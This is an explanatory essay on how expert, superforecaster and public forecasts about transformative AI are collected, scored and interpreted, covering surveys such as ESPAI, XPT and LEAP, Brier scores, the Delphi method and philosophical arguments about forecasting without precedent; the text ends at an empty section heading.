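# Expert and Public Forecasts About Transformative Technology: What They Are Evidence For

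## What are these forecasts, and how are they judged?

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, when, and with what effect on society, usually with a date or a probability attached. Some forecasts are calculated, and others come from asking people. Over the past decade, researchers have asked thousands of people about artificial intelligence (AI), which many expect to be a transformative technology, meaning one that changes society as much as electricity or agriculture did. Researchers, journalists and officials cite the answers when they argue about what to prepare for and how soon.

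Forecasts of closely related events can seem inconsistent. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the answers into a single curve, which reaches a 50% chance in 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another randomly chosen part of the sample was asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined curve reaches 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the date for occupations is 69 years later.

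The odd gap between the two dates persists in a newer round of answers, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098. Both are earlier than before, but they are still 56 years apart.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two forecasts differ, though the wording of the questions may be one cause. If both questions describe the same event, 2047 and 2116 cannot both be good estimates of when it will happen. It is therefore unclear whether a forecast like 2047 is evidence about machines, about how much AI researchers know, or mainly about what those researchers hope for, fear and stand to gain.

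### What makes a forecast checkable

To check a forecast, people need a date, a probability, a description of the event precise enough that two strangers would agree whether it had happened, and a rule that names the evidence and the judge. "AI will change medicine" can't be checked this way, because no future state of medicine would show it to be wrong. Forecasters use the word "resolution" for both the point at which they can check a forecast against what happened and the rule they use to check it. The probability is normally subjective, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects the event, whether or not it is based on a frequency or model.

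*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey designed so that its forecasts could be checked simply by looking up the results. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast markers of AI progress, including results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The organisers promised to resolve the questions at the end of 2025.

The 2047 question is looser. AI Impacts told respondents to leave aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This definition is careful, but it isn't a resolution rule, because it doesn't specify who would judge the outcome or which tasks "every task" includes. The survey's narrower questions, on 39 separate tasks such as folding laundry, come closer. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one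 of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. A demonstration would show that a task is feasible, but the lack of one wouldn't show that it is infeasible, since the laboratories may not have tried.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster has called a hundred different things 70% likely, about seventy of them should have happened. One outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event that is 70% likely will not happen about three times in ten. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

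The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, catches this. For a single question it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. The forecaster who always says 30% in the rainy town averages 0.21, and an equally well-calibrated colleague who can tell some of the wet days from the dry ones does better.

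Squaring the difference also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. In general, a person who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

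Forecasts about transformative technology are hard to score because the score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and most people who make a forecast about 2100 will no longer be working by then. The score also barely reflects disagreements about rare events. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Their probabilities differ tenfold, but the difference between their scores almost disappears when averaged with scores on ordinary questions.

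### Ways of collecting forecasts

The simplest method is the one-off survey. Organisers send out questions, and each person answers alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. A survey can reach thousands of people, but they usually have no stake in being right. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents got $50 for taking part, which they could give to charity, regardless of what they predicted.

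The Delphi method adds feedback. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. The organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questionnaire. Members reply anonymously, often with their reasons. The organisers then send round a summary of the answers and reasons, and members answer again, changing their answers if they wish. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop shifting, and the last round is the result. Anonymity keeps well-known members from swaying the others by reputation, although critics suspect that the feedback itself pushes members toward agreement.

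MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recently used the method with the University of Queensland to study AI risks. Their panel of 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 categories of risk, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The panel judged each risk twice, once assuming that things go on as they are and once assuming cost-effective countermeasures. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. It went through three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

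In a forecasting tournament, people answer a set of questions, often revise their forecasts as news comes in, and compete for the best score. When the questions resolve soon, the organisers get a track record for every participant, which a one-off survey about the distant future cannot provide.

A prediction market rewards accuracy with money instead of a score. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 40 cents, someone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain 20 cents per contract, and their buying pushes the price up. One can therefore read the price as the traders' combined probability, but only roughly, because a contract on an event decades away ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere, and nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction.

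The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses markets, surveys and "compute-centric" models, which project from trends in processing power and hardware investment. Grace and colleagues likewise separate model-based forecasts from judgement-based ones. The two kinds overlap, since somebody has to choose the model and its inputs.

### Whom the organisers ask

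Domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject. AI Impacts identifies them by recent publication at certain venues, so a specialist in one narrow area of computer vision counts the same as someone who studies the progress of the whole field. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that influence the technology.

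A superforecaster is a person selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which entered a tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The team applied it to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes superforecasters as the people with the best record on geopolitical events. The case for consulting them rests entirely on that record, which consists largely of political and economic questions over months. The selection process never tested how far their skill carries over to forecasting a new technology across decades.

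Organisers also ask the general public, usually through a sample meant to resemble the population. Few people in such a sample have special knowledge or a forecasting record, so their forecasts are a useful baseline. If experts' forecasts are no more accurate than the public's, expertise is adding little.

### ESPAI, XPT and LEAP

The dates 2047 and 2116 come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. For the 2023 round, the organisers widened the pool from two venues to six (five conferences and a journal), collected the names of people who had published there in 2022, and found 20,066 email addresses. Of the people whose addresses worked, 15% responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that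 this was to avoid drawing in people with strong views on risk. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate. In the 2024 round, the response rate fell to 10%. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 entered the analysis after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

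Each ESPAI respondent sees only a random part of the questionnaire, so 1,714 answers lie behind the date 2047 and 774 behind 2116. Half of the respondents give the number of years until they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. The other half give probabilities for set intervals, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Either way the analysts have three points per person, to which they fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) giving that person's probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) for every year *t*. They then average the curves of all *n* respondents,

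*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*,

and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year need not be anybody's opinion. If one respondent puts the chance by 2040 at 90% and another puts it at 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, though neither of them would call it even odds. Some people answer "never", which the analysts entered in 2023 as 100 million years. Because they average probabilities and not years, such an answer pulls the curve down a little without swamping everyone else's.

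The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked 169 experts and superforecasters the same questions about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. On the question of extinction through AI, Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 general experts on existential risk. Over four stages, participants forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way. The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, so participants had a reason to write arguments that might persuade someone who disagreed.

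The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 as a three-year project. It has about 339 experts, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists. It also collects forecasts from superforecasters and a sample of the public. The surveys go out monthly, according to the project's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A standing panel lets the organisers track how opinion changes as events unfold and score short-range forecasts before the project ends.

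Some LEAP questions are resolved by the panel's own later opinion rather than an outside fact. One described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would later pick each as the closest match to what happened. The post *Introducing LEAP* presented the average answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. These are different quantities, because a person could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded the passage in its report to match the question the panel had answered.

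## Can an opinion about the future count as scientific evidence?

Scientists usually support a claim with observations, but a forecaster can observe only the past and present and must reason from them to the future. Few people object to calling a forecast scientific if the reasoning uses a well-tested law, as when an astronomer computes the date of an eclipse. An AI researcher who estimates a 50% chance that machines will have some ability by 2040 has no such law. The estimate is an opinion, and the leading philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century did not count opinions as evidence.

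### Helmer and Rescher's argument

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the standard view in 1948. They held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can explain an eclipse by deducing it from the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The same deduction, made before the event, is a prediction. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel added a second, inductive kind of explanation and prediction, which uses laws that hold only with some probability. On either version, a forecast made without a law was only a guess.

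This was awkward for the RAND Corporation, whose researchers advised the US military on nuclear strategy. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) describes how these researchers thought extrapolating from statistics would not be enough, because data were scarce and a few people's decisions could suddenly change the situation. Olaf Helmer, a co-inventor of the Delphi method, and his colleague Nicholas Rescher looked for a philosophical justification for asking experts instead.

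Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure only in the exact sciences. In the 1960 RAND edition, they count engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact.

An event can have a good explanation even when there was no good reason to predict it. *What Constitutes a “Good” Prevision?* (Facioni, 2025) recounts the philosopher Michael Scriven's example of paresis, a disorder that syphilis causes in a small share of patients. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to an earlier syphilis infection, but should predict that a patient with syphilis will not develop paresis, because most do not. Conversely, a falling barometer is a good reason to predict a storm but does not explain it.

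According to Facioni, Hempel defended his view against the paresis example by replying that doctors may not yet know which further factors decide who falls ill, and that an explanation including those factors would also predict the illness. But he accepted his critics' other point, that an argument can be good enough for a prediction without explaining anything. Helmer and Rescher's case depends only on this second point, because if people can predict successfully without a full explanation, forecasters don't have to wait until the relevant laws are known.

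Helmer and Rescher argued that, in the meantime, a forecaster may be able to rely on loose generalisations, which they called quasi-laws. An explanation has to show convincingly why an event occurred, but a prediction only has to make one outcome more credible than the alternatives. "A new drug takes about ten years to reach patients" has exceptions, but people who know the industry can often tell when to expect one. Much of what they know has never been written down, and they might struggle to put it into words. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, count this reliance on local, tacit and personal knowledge among the four basic theses of Helmer's approach. If the knowledge exists only in people's heads, the practical way to use it is to ask them for a probability.

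An expert's opinion about the future can support a conclusion without proving it. In *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies*, Aligica (2003) argues that predictive arguments in general work this way, and calls them evidential rather than demonstrative. Expert opinion can be evidence in this sense even if it is sometimes wrong, just as a barometer reading can.

### The conditions on the expert

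Helmer and Rescher counted specialists as predictive experts only if they were rational, knew their field well, and had a record of successful predictions.

A "rational" expert, in their sense, gives probabilities that are consistent with one another, or is at least willing to correct an inconsistency when somebody points it out. The expert's probabilities also stay roughly the same until new evidence arrives, and then move in the right direction. In simple cases where the evidence settles the probability, such as the toss of a fair coin, the expert gives that probability.

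An expert's record of success is hard to judge because some predictions are easy to get right. Where the weather rarely changes, anyone can forecast it well by saying that tomorrow will be like today. A quack who promises every patient a recovery "in due time" will also often be right, because most patients recover anyway. Helmer and Rescher therefore compared the expert with an ordinary person or, in stricter tests, with someone with general knowledge of the field. They also wanted the expert's probabilities to be well calibrated.

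Large surveys of AI researchers meet only some of these conditions. AI Impacts' respondents had published at leading venues, which is decent evidence that they know the field, but the organisers did not ask for a forecasting record. The test of consistency is also incomplete, because no respondent had to reconcile a date for "every task" with a date for "every occupation". Since AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, many respondents would probably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both separately. Helmer and Rescher's condition allows respondents to correct such contradictions, but nobody knows how many would have done so on seeing the two dates side by side.

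RAND's practice also fell short of the theory. Dayé distinguishes a prediction, which people believe only because of who made it, from a forecast, which comes with evidence that specialists have assessed. (Elsewhere in this literature the two words are usually interchangeable.) In his account, Helmer and Rescher justified using experts to produce forecasts, but the large Delphi study that RAND ran in 1963 went back to collecting predictions. He also points out that when officials asked experts how to learn about the future, the experts recommended asking experts, a circularity the researchers hardly noticed.

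A record of success can break this circle, but only if something other than expert opinion decides what counts as a success. In *Delphi Critique*, Harold Sackman (1975), also of RAND, objected to checking old Delphi forecasts by asking experts whether they had come true, because this uses one opinion to confirm another. He also recalled a Delphi study, published by Helmer, of the 1952 US presidential election. Its seven panellists converged on Adlai Stevenson after four rounds, but Dwight Eisenhower won. One miss cannot show that the method is unreliable, but this one could be added to a record because the election result settled whether the forecast was right.

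### Calculating what an opinion is worth

Helmer and Rescher explain why an expert's opinion can be evidence, but not how much anyone should change their mind on hearing it. Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate this. It treats a person's statement like any other observation and compares how probable the statement would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

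odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will be able to do some task by 2040, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An expert then says that it is "likely". Suppose experts of this kind say "likely" with probability 0.6 when such claims are true and 0.4 when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The expert's opinion should therefore raise the listener's estimate modestly, from 20% to 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

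The size of the change depends on the gap between 0.6 and 0.4, not on how confident or distinguished the expert is. If experts would say "likely" with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. This could realistically happen, since people may have joined a field because they already believed it would succeed. Their optimism would then reflect who joins the field, and a survey that found it would not be evidence about whether they were right.

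In settled subjects the ratio can be much larger. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, defends arguments from expert opinion against general scepticism, and argues that in many cases an expert's statement makes a claim highly likely to be true. A chemist who says that two substances will react violently has probably seen similar substances react before, and would have said something else if those had not reacted. For forecasts, the 0.6 and 0.4 should ideally come from a record of earlier forecasts, which is why Helmer and Rescher's condition matters so much. But for an event without precedent, it is unclear which earlier cases belong in the record.

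Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. If ten independent experts all say "likely", the listener multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 57.7 in total, which raises the probability from 20% to about 94%. If the ten have all read the same report and are repeating its conclusion, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to 27%.

Even when the claim is true, though, ten independent experts like these would all say "likely" only about 0.6% of the time. A more typical result is six saying "likely" and four saying "unlikely". The four "unlikely" answers cancel four of the "likely" ones, which leaves a ratio of 1.5² = 2.25 and a probability of 36%.

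The same arithmetic gives absurd answers for a big survey. If 600 of 1,000 independent experts said "likely", the odds in favour of the claim would be a number with more than thirty digits. A 60–40 split in a questionnaire can't justify that much confidence about 2040. The mistake is to assume that the experts are independent. Researchers in one field read the same papers, meet at the same conferences and see the same product launches, so they tend to err in the same direction. If the errors in their numerical estimates had a fairly weak correlation of 0.1, the average of all the estimates would never be more precise than the average of ten independent ones, however many people took part. The thousands of answers that AI Impacts collected show precisely what respondents think, but they are not thousands of separate pieces of evidence about machines.

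### When the experts give their reasons

An opinion is also weaker evidence once the listener knows what it was based on. Suppose the expert says "likely" only because of a new test result. A listener who has not seen the result can learn something from the opinion, but one who has seen it, and understands it as well as the expert does, learns nothing more, because the expert would have said "likely" after that result whether or not the claim is true. Given the result, the likelihood ratio of the opinion is 1. If the result alone justifies moving from 20% to 27%, a listener who then updates again on the opinion counts the same evidence twice and wrongly ends up at 36%.

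An expert's opinion usually still has some value as evidence after the expert has explained it, because few listeners understand the reasons as well as the expert does. A layperson may not notice that a technical argument is missing an assumption, so it is somewhat reassuring if an expert has found none missing. The written reasons also leave out the tacit knowledge that Helmer and Rescher had in mind. The opinion adds less as the explanation gets better and the audience more competent.

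There is good reason to ask experts to explain their forecasts. In their guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Meyer and Booker define expert judgement to include both the answers to technical questions and the thinking behind them. Readers given only a list of dates can't tell whether five hundred people had different reasons or all had the same one, and they can't discount the opinions of people whose reasons have since turned out to be wrong.

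### Evidence about a technology and evidence about a field

A survey of researchers is most directly evidence of what those researchers believe. Using it as evidence about the technology requires two more inferences. The first is from the people who answered to the field as a whole, and better sampling and higher response rates can strengthen it. The second is from what the field believes to what will happen, and it depends on the likelihood ratio. A better sample doesn't strengthen this second inference. If every AI researcher had answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 15% response rate would no longer be a concern, but the forecast of 2047 could still be badly wrong.

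The beliefs of a field are worth knowing in their own right. If a politician claims that no serious researcher worries about some danger, a survey can refute this, whether or not the danger is real. Beliefs also affect what happens, because researchers choose projects and investors choose companies partly based on what they expect. Confusion arises when a writer reports that "experts believe there is an even chance by 2047" and a reader remembers only "there is an even chance by 2047", which can be false even if experts do believe it.

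### Popper's objection

Everything so far assumes that there is something for the experts to know. Karl Popper doubted this for events that depend on new knowledge. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. To that extent, he concluded, nobody can predict the future course of history. His central claim was that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Predicting a discovery in full would require stating it, which would mean the discovery had already been made.

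The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts that the wheel will be invented has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so has already invented it.

The argument is sound for the content of a discovery, but most technology forecasts state only that something will be possible, or when. A person can have good evidence about that without knowing how it will be done. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners did not know the sequence of human DNA, but they expected to have it in about fifteen years. They announced the project complete in 2003. The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have said that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without knowing what it would look like.

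Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, and Rescher later wrote a book, *Predicting the Future*, on the limits of prediction. According to the publisher's description, much of what people would like to know in advance is unpredictable, but there is a vast amount of successful prediction in applied sciences such as medicine, meteorology and engineering.

The planners of the genome project, however, already had a method that worked, and could estimate how much faster and cheaper it had to become. A forecaster who thinks that existing AI methods will reach some ability with more computing power and steady refinement is in a similar position. Someone who thinks that a fundamental idea is still missing has a harder task, because they must estimate how long it will take people to find an idea that nobody can describe. Popper's argument explains why specialist knowledge may be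 of little help with this second kind of forecast, though it does not make the forecast impossible. A researcher can know everything about today's methods without knowing how far away an unknown one is, so two researchers can agree on every technical fact and still give dates decades apart.

### Expert judgement in scientific assessments

Official bodies that summarise research for governments cannot avoid expert judgement, and some have developed rules for it. The best-known rules are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC uses two scales. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. "Likelihood" is a probability, where "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The rules allow a likelihood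 to be based on statistics, models or formally collected expert views, but they require an explanation of how it was reached.

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of an outcome, so it can report a number while showing how weak the support for it is. Its 2021 report gave a likely range of sea-level rise under very high emissions, but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets might collapse. The IPCC based these higher projections partly on structured expert judgement and labelled them "low confidence". AI surveys usually report a probability without a separate confidence rating, so a 50% based on detailed study counts the same in the average as a 50% that means "I have no idea".

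In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan, an engineer who had run many expert elicitations, considers experts' probabilities a valuable addition to other evidence for public policy, but not a cheap replacement for research. He says organisers should use the best available studies first, and turn to experts only if those studies leave too much uncertainty for a decision that cannot wait. He also insists that experts give numbers, because they can mean very different things by the same word. When he asked a small group of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what "likely" meant, the lowest probabilities they would attach to the word differed by a factor of about ten thousand. The calculation above gave "likely" a fixed meaning, but real experts do not always share one.

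In the methods Morgan describes, an interviewer may spend hours with each expert, reviewing the evidence and asking how an extreme result could come about before writing down any probability. Some organisers also score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. A questionnaire that thousands of people fill in by themselves cannot include these steps, so Morgan's endorsement of careful elicitation does not automatically apply to it.

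*Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that the recommendations of a US federal health agency rank Delphi results as the lowest level of evidence about causes, below experiments and correlational studies. Yet doctors use Delphi panels to write the guidelines that other doctors follow. A panel's opinion about a drug adds little if a trial can show whether the drug works, but low-ranking evidence may be all there is when no trial can answer the question. Similarly, no experiment today can show what machines will do in 2040, although experiments on current systems can rule out some claims about how fast they are improving.

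The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handles the problem more cautiously than most surveys do. It relies mainly on published research about what AI systems can already do and what harm they have caused. It describes how widely experts disagree about whether people might lose control of future systems, without combining their opinions into one probability. A combined number would have hidden this disagreement, which is one of the few things that expert opinion on this question firmly establishes, though policymakers who want a single number will find the approach frustrating.

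### What the survey authors claim

People who run large AI surveys tend to claim less for the results than people who quote them. Grace and colleagues warn that forecasting is difficult and that subject specialists have often done it badly. They call the answers educated guesses and want readers to consider them alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. They argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess because they know the technology and have watched it develop. In Helmer and Rescher's terms, this argument relies on the researchers' background knowledge and does not claim that they have a record of accurate forecasts.

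Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were similarly careful about their earlier survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people from four groups, including participants at two conferences and 100 of the most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by about 2040. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, and that readers should take the results with some grains of salt. They thought the answers still justified studying the risks of such machines, which is a much weaker conclusion than predicting their arrival around 2040.

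A common complaint about AI forecasts is that people put human-level machines about 25 years away no matter when they are asked. If that were true, the answer "25 years" would be equally probable whether or not the machines were close. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it would provide no evidence about the date.

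## Can a probability mean anything for an event without precedent?

Helmer and Rescher wanted experts to have a record of successful predictions. Nobody can have such a record for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would survive it to check the forecast. People still estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and officials sometimes quote those estimates.

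Whether a probability means anything for an event without precedent depends on how probability is defined. If it is a frequency, the share of similar cases in which an event happens, then an event with no similar cases has no probability. A subjective probability, which is how strongly a person believes the event will happen, doesn't require similar cases. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance should be willing to pay more to prevent it than someone who gives it 0.1%, so the number has a clear meaning even if the person has no good reason for choosing it.

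In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they object to using estimates of existential risk from AI, mainly the risk that it wipes out humanity, in public policy. In their view, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking to be trusted because of a good forecasting record. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

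### Past cases and theories

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, such as those in the same city. These similar cases are a reference class. The insurer could also group drivers by age or type of car, so no reference class is uniquely correct. But Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of whether Greece would leave the euro, which one could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

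People have proposed the extinctions of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people as comparisons for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps estimate whether people will build an AI far more capable than themselves, or lose control of it. They concede that similarity is a matter of degree, so their claim is about how much the choice of comparison matters. An estimate will probably be high if it starts from the species that humans have wiped out and near zero if it starts from earlier inventions, and no data can settle which comparison is better.

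Data on smaller disasters don't necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found that attacks became rarer in a regular way as the death toll rose. Extending this trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this estimate very seriously. The trend holds for death tolls that differ by a factor of a thousand, and would have to continue for another factor of ten million. If it bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

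Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid impacts as an exception, because physics connects the small cases to the large one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often larger asteroids should hit the Earth. From nuclear weapons test data and a few physical assumptions, they can also work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two results gives a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

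Even this calculation covers only the physical part of the risk. As titotal points out, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this problem is worse for AI. It makes sense to calculate the asteroid risk assuming that people do nothing, but if people did nothing there would be no AI. Companies also try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of product development, so there is no obvious "no precautions" case to start from. The risk from AI depends on human decisions throughout, including those people make after hearing the forecast.

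The theories tried for AI are much weaker than the asteroid model. Some forecasters assume that a human-level machine would need roughly as many computations as a human brain, and make further assumptions to estimate that number. Even if these assumptions are right, they do not help to estimate how likely people would be to lose control of the machine.

Other forecasters break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. titotal recalls that the American election forecaster Nate Silver used this method in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver identified six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 2%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. His most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives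 the early ones is probably strong enough to survive the later ones too. Forecasters who multiply steps towards an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake, and they have no comparable outcome to check their estimates against.

### Whether a good record helps

Some estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI in the XPT were at least a hundred times higher than others. A forecaster's record normally helps us decide whom to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is too unlike anything people have successfully forecast for a record to carry over. If someone who had been right about many elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would not change their minds about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections is no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings.

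They add that a forecaster's track record would not show whether they exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is the better forecaster, but it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million.

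It takes so many questions because the error barely changes the score. If the true probability *p* is below 1%, reporting 1% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.01 − *p*)², which is at most 0.0001. This affects only one question in a hundred, so the average score over all questions worsens by about 0.0000003. By their estimate, luck typically shifts the score on a single question by about 0.3. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it falls to the size of the error's effect only after about (0.3/0.0000003)² questions, or a trillion.

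An error that barely lowers a forecaster's score can still have serious consequences in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a major hurricane. A 0.1% chance that one is about to strike may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify significant preparations, and a 10% chance could mean mandatory evacuations.

However, the numbers in the thought experiment are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so each has their own good and bad luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score. That is far fewer than a trillion, but still far more than any tournament could ask one person.

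The mix of questions matters even more. Suppose a test consists only of rare, independent events. One forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of the first 300 happens. The probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if 1% were right, but almost 100% if one in a million were right. Only 300 questions therefore produce a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the lower number.

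Organisers could use a test like this to find people who habitually overestimate rare events. titotal describes how someone might acquire the habit. A man who knows little about supervolcanoes wants to be humble about the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He feels 99% confidence that it won't happen would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high.

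If a forecaster predicted ordinary rare events accurately, we would have some reason to trust their low probabilities in general, but this would not show that their probability of human extinction from AI was right. That probability can't be tested the same way, because the test would need hundreds of separate, comparable occasions on which AI might have ended humanity. Past years without a catastrophe don't count as such occasions, because AI systems were not yet capable of causing one.

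### Rewarding people for predicting each other

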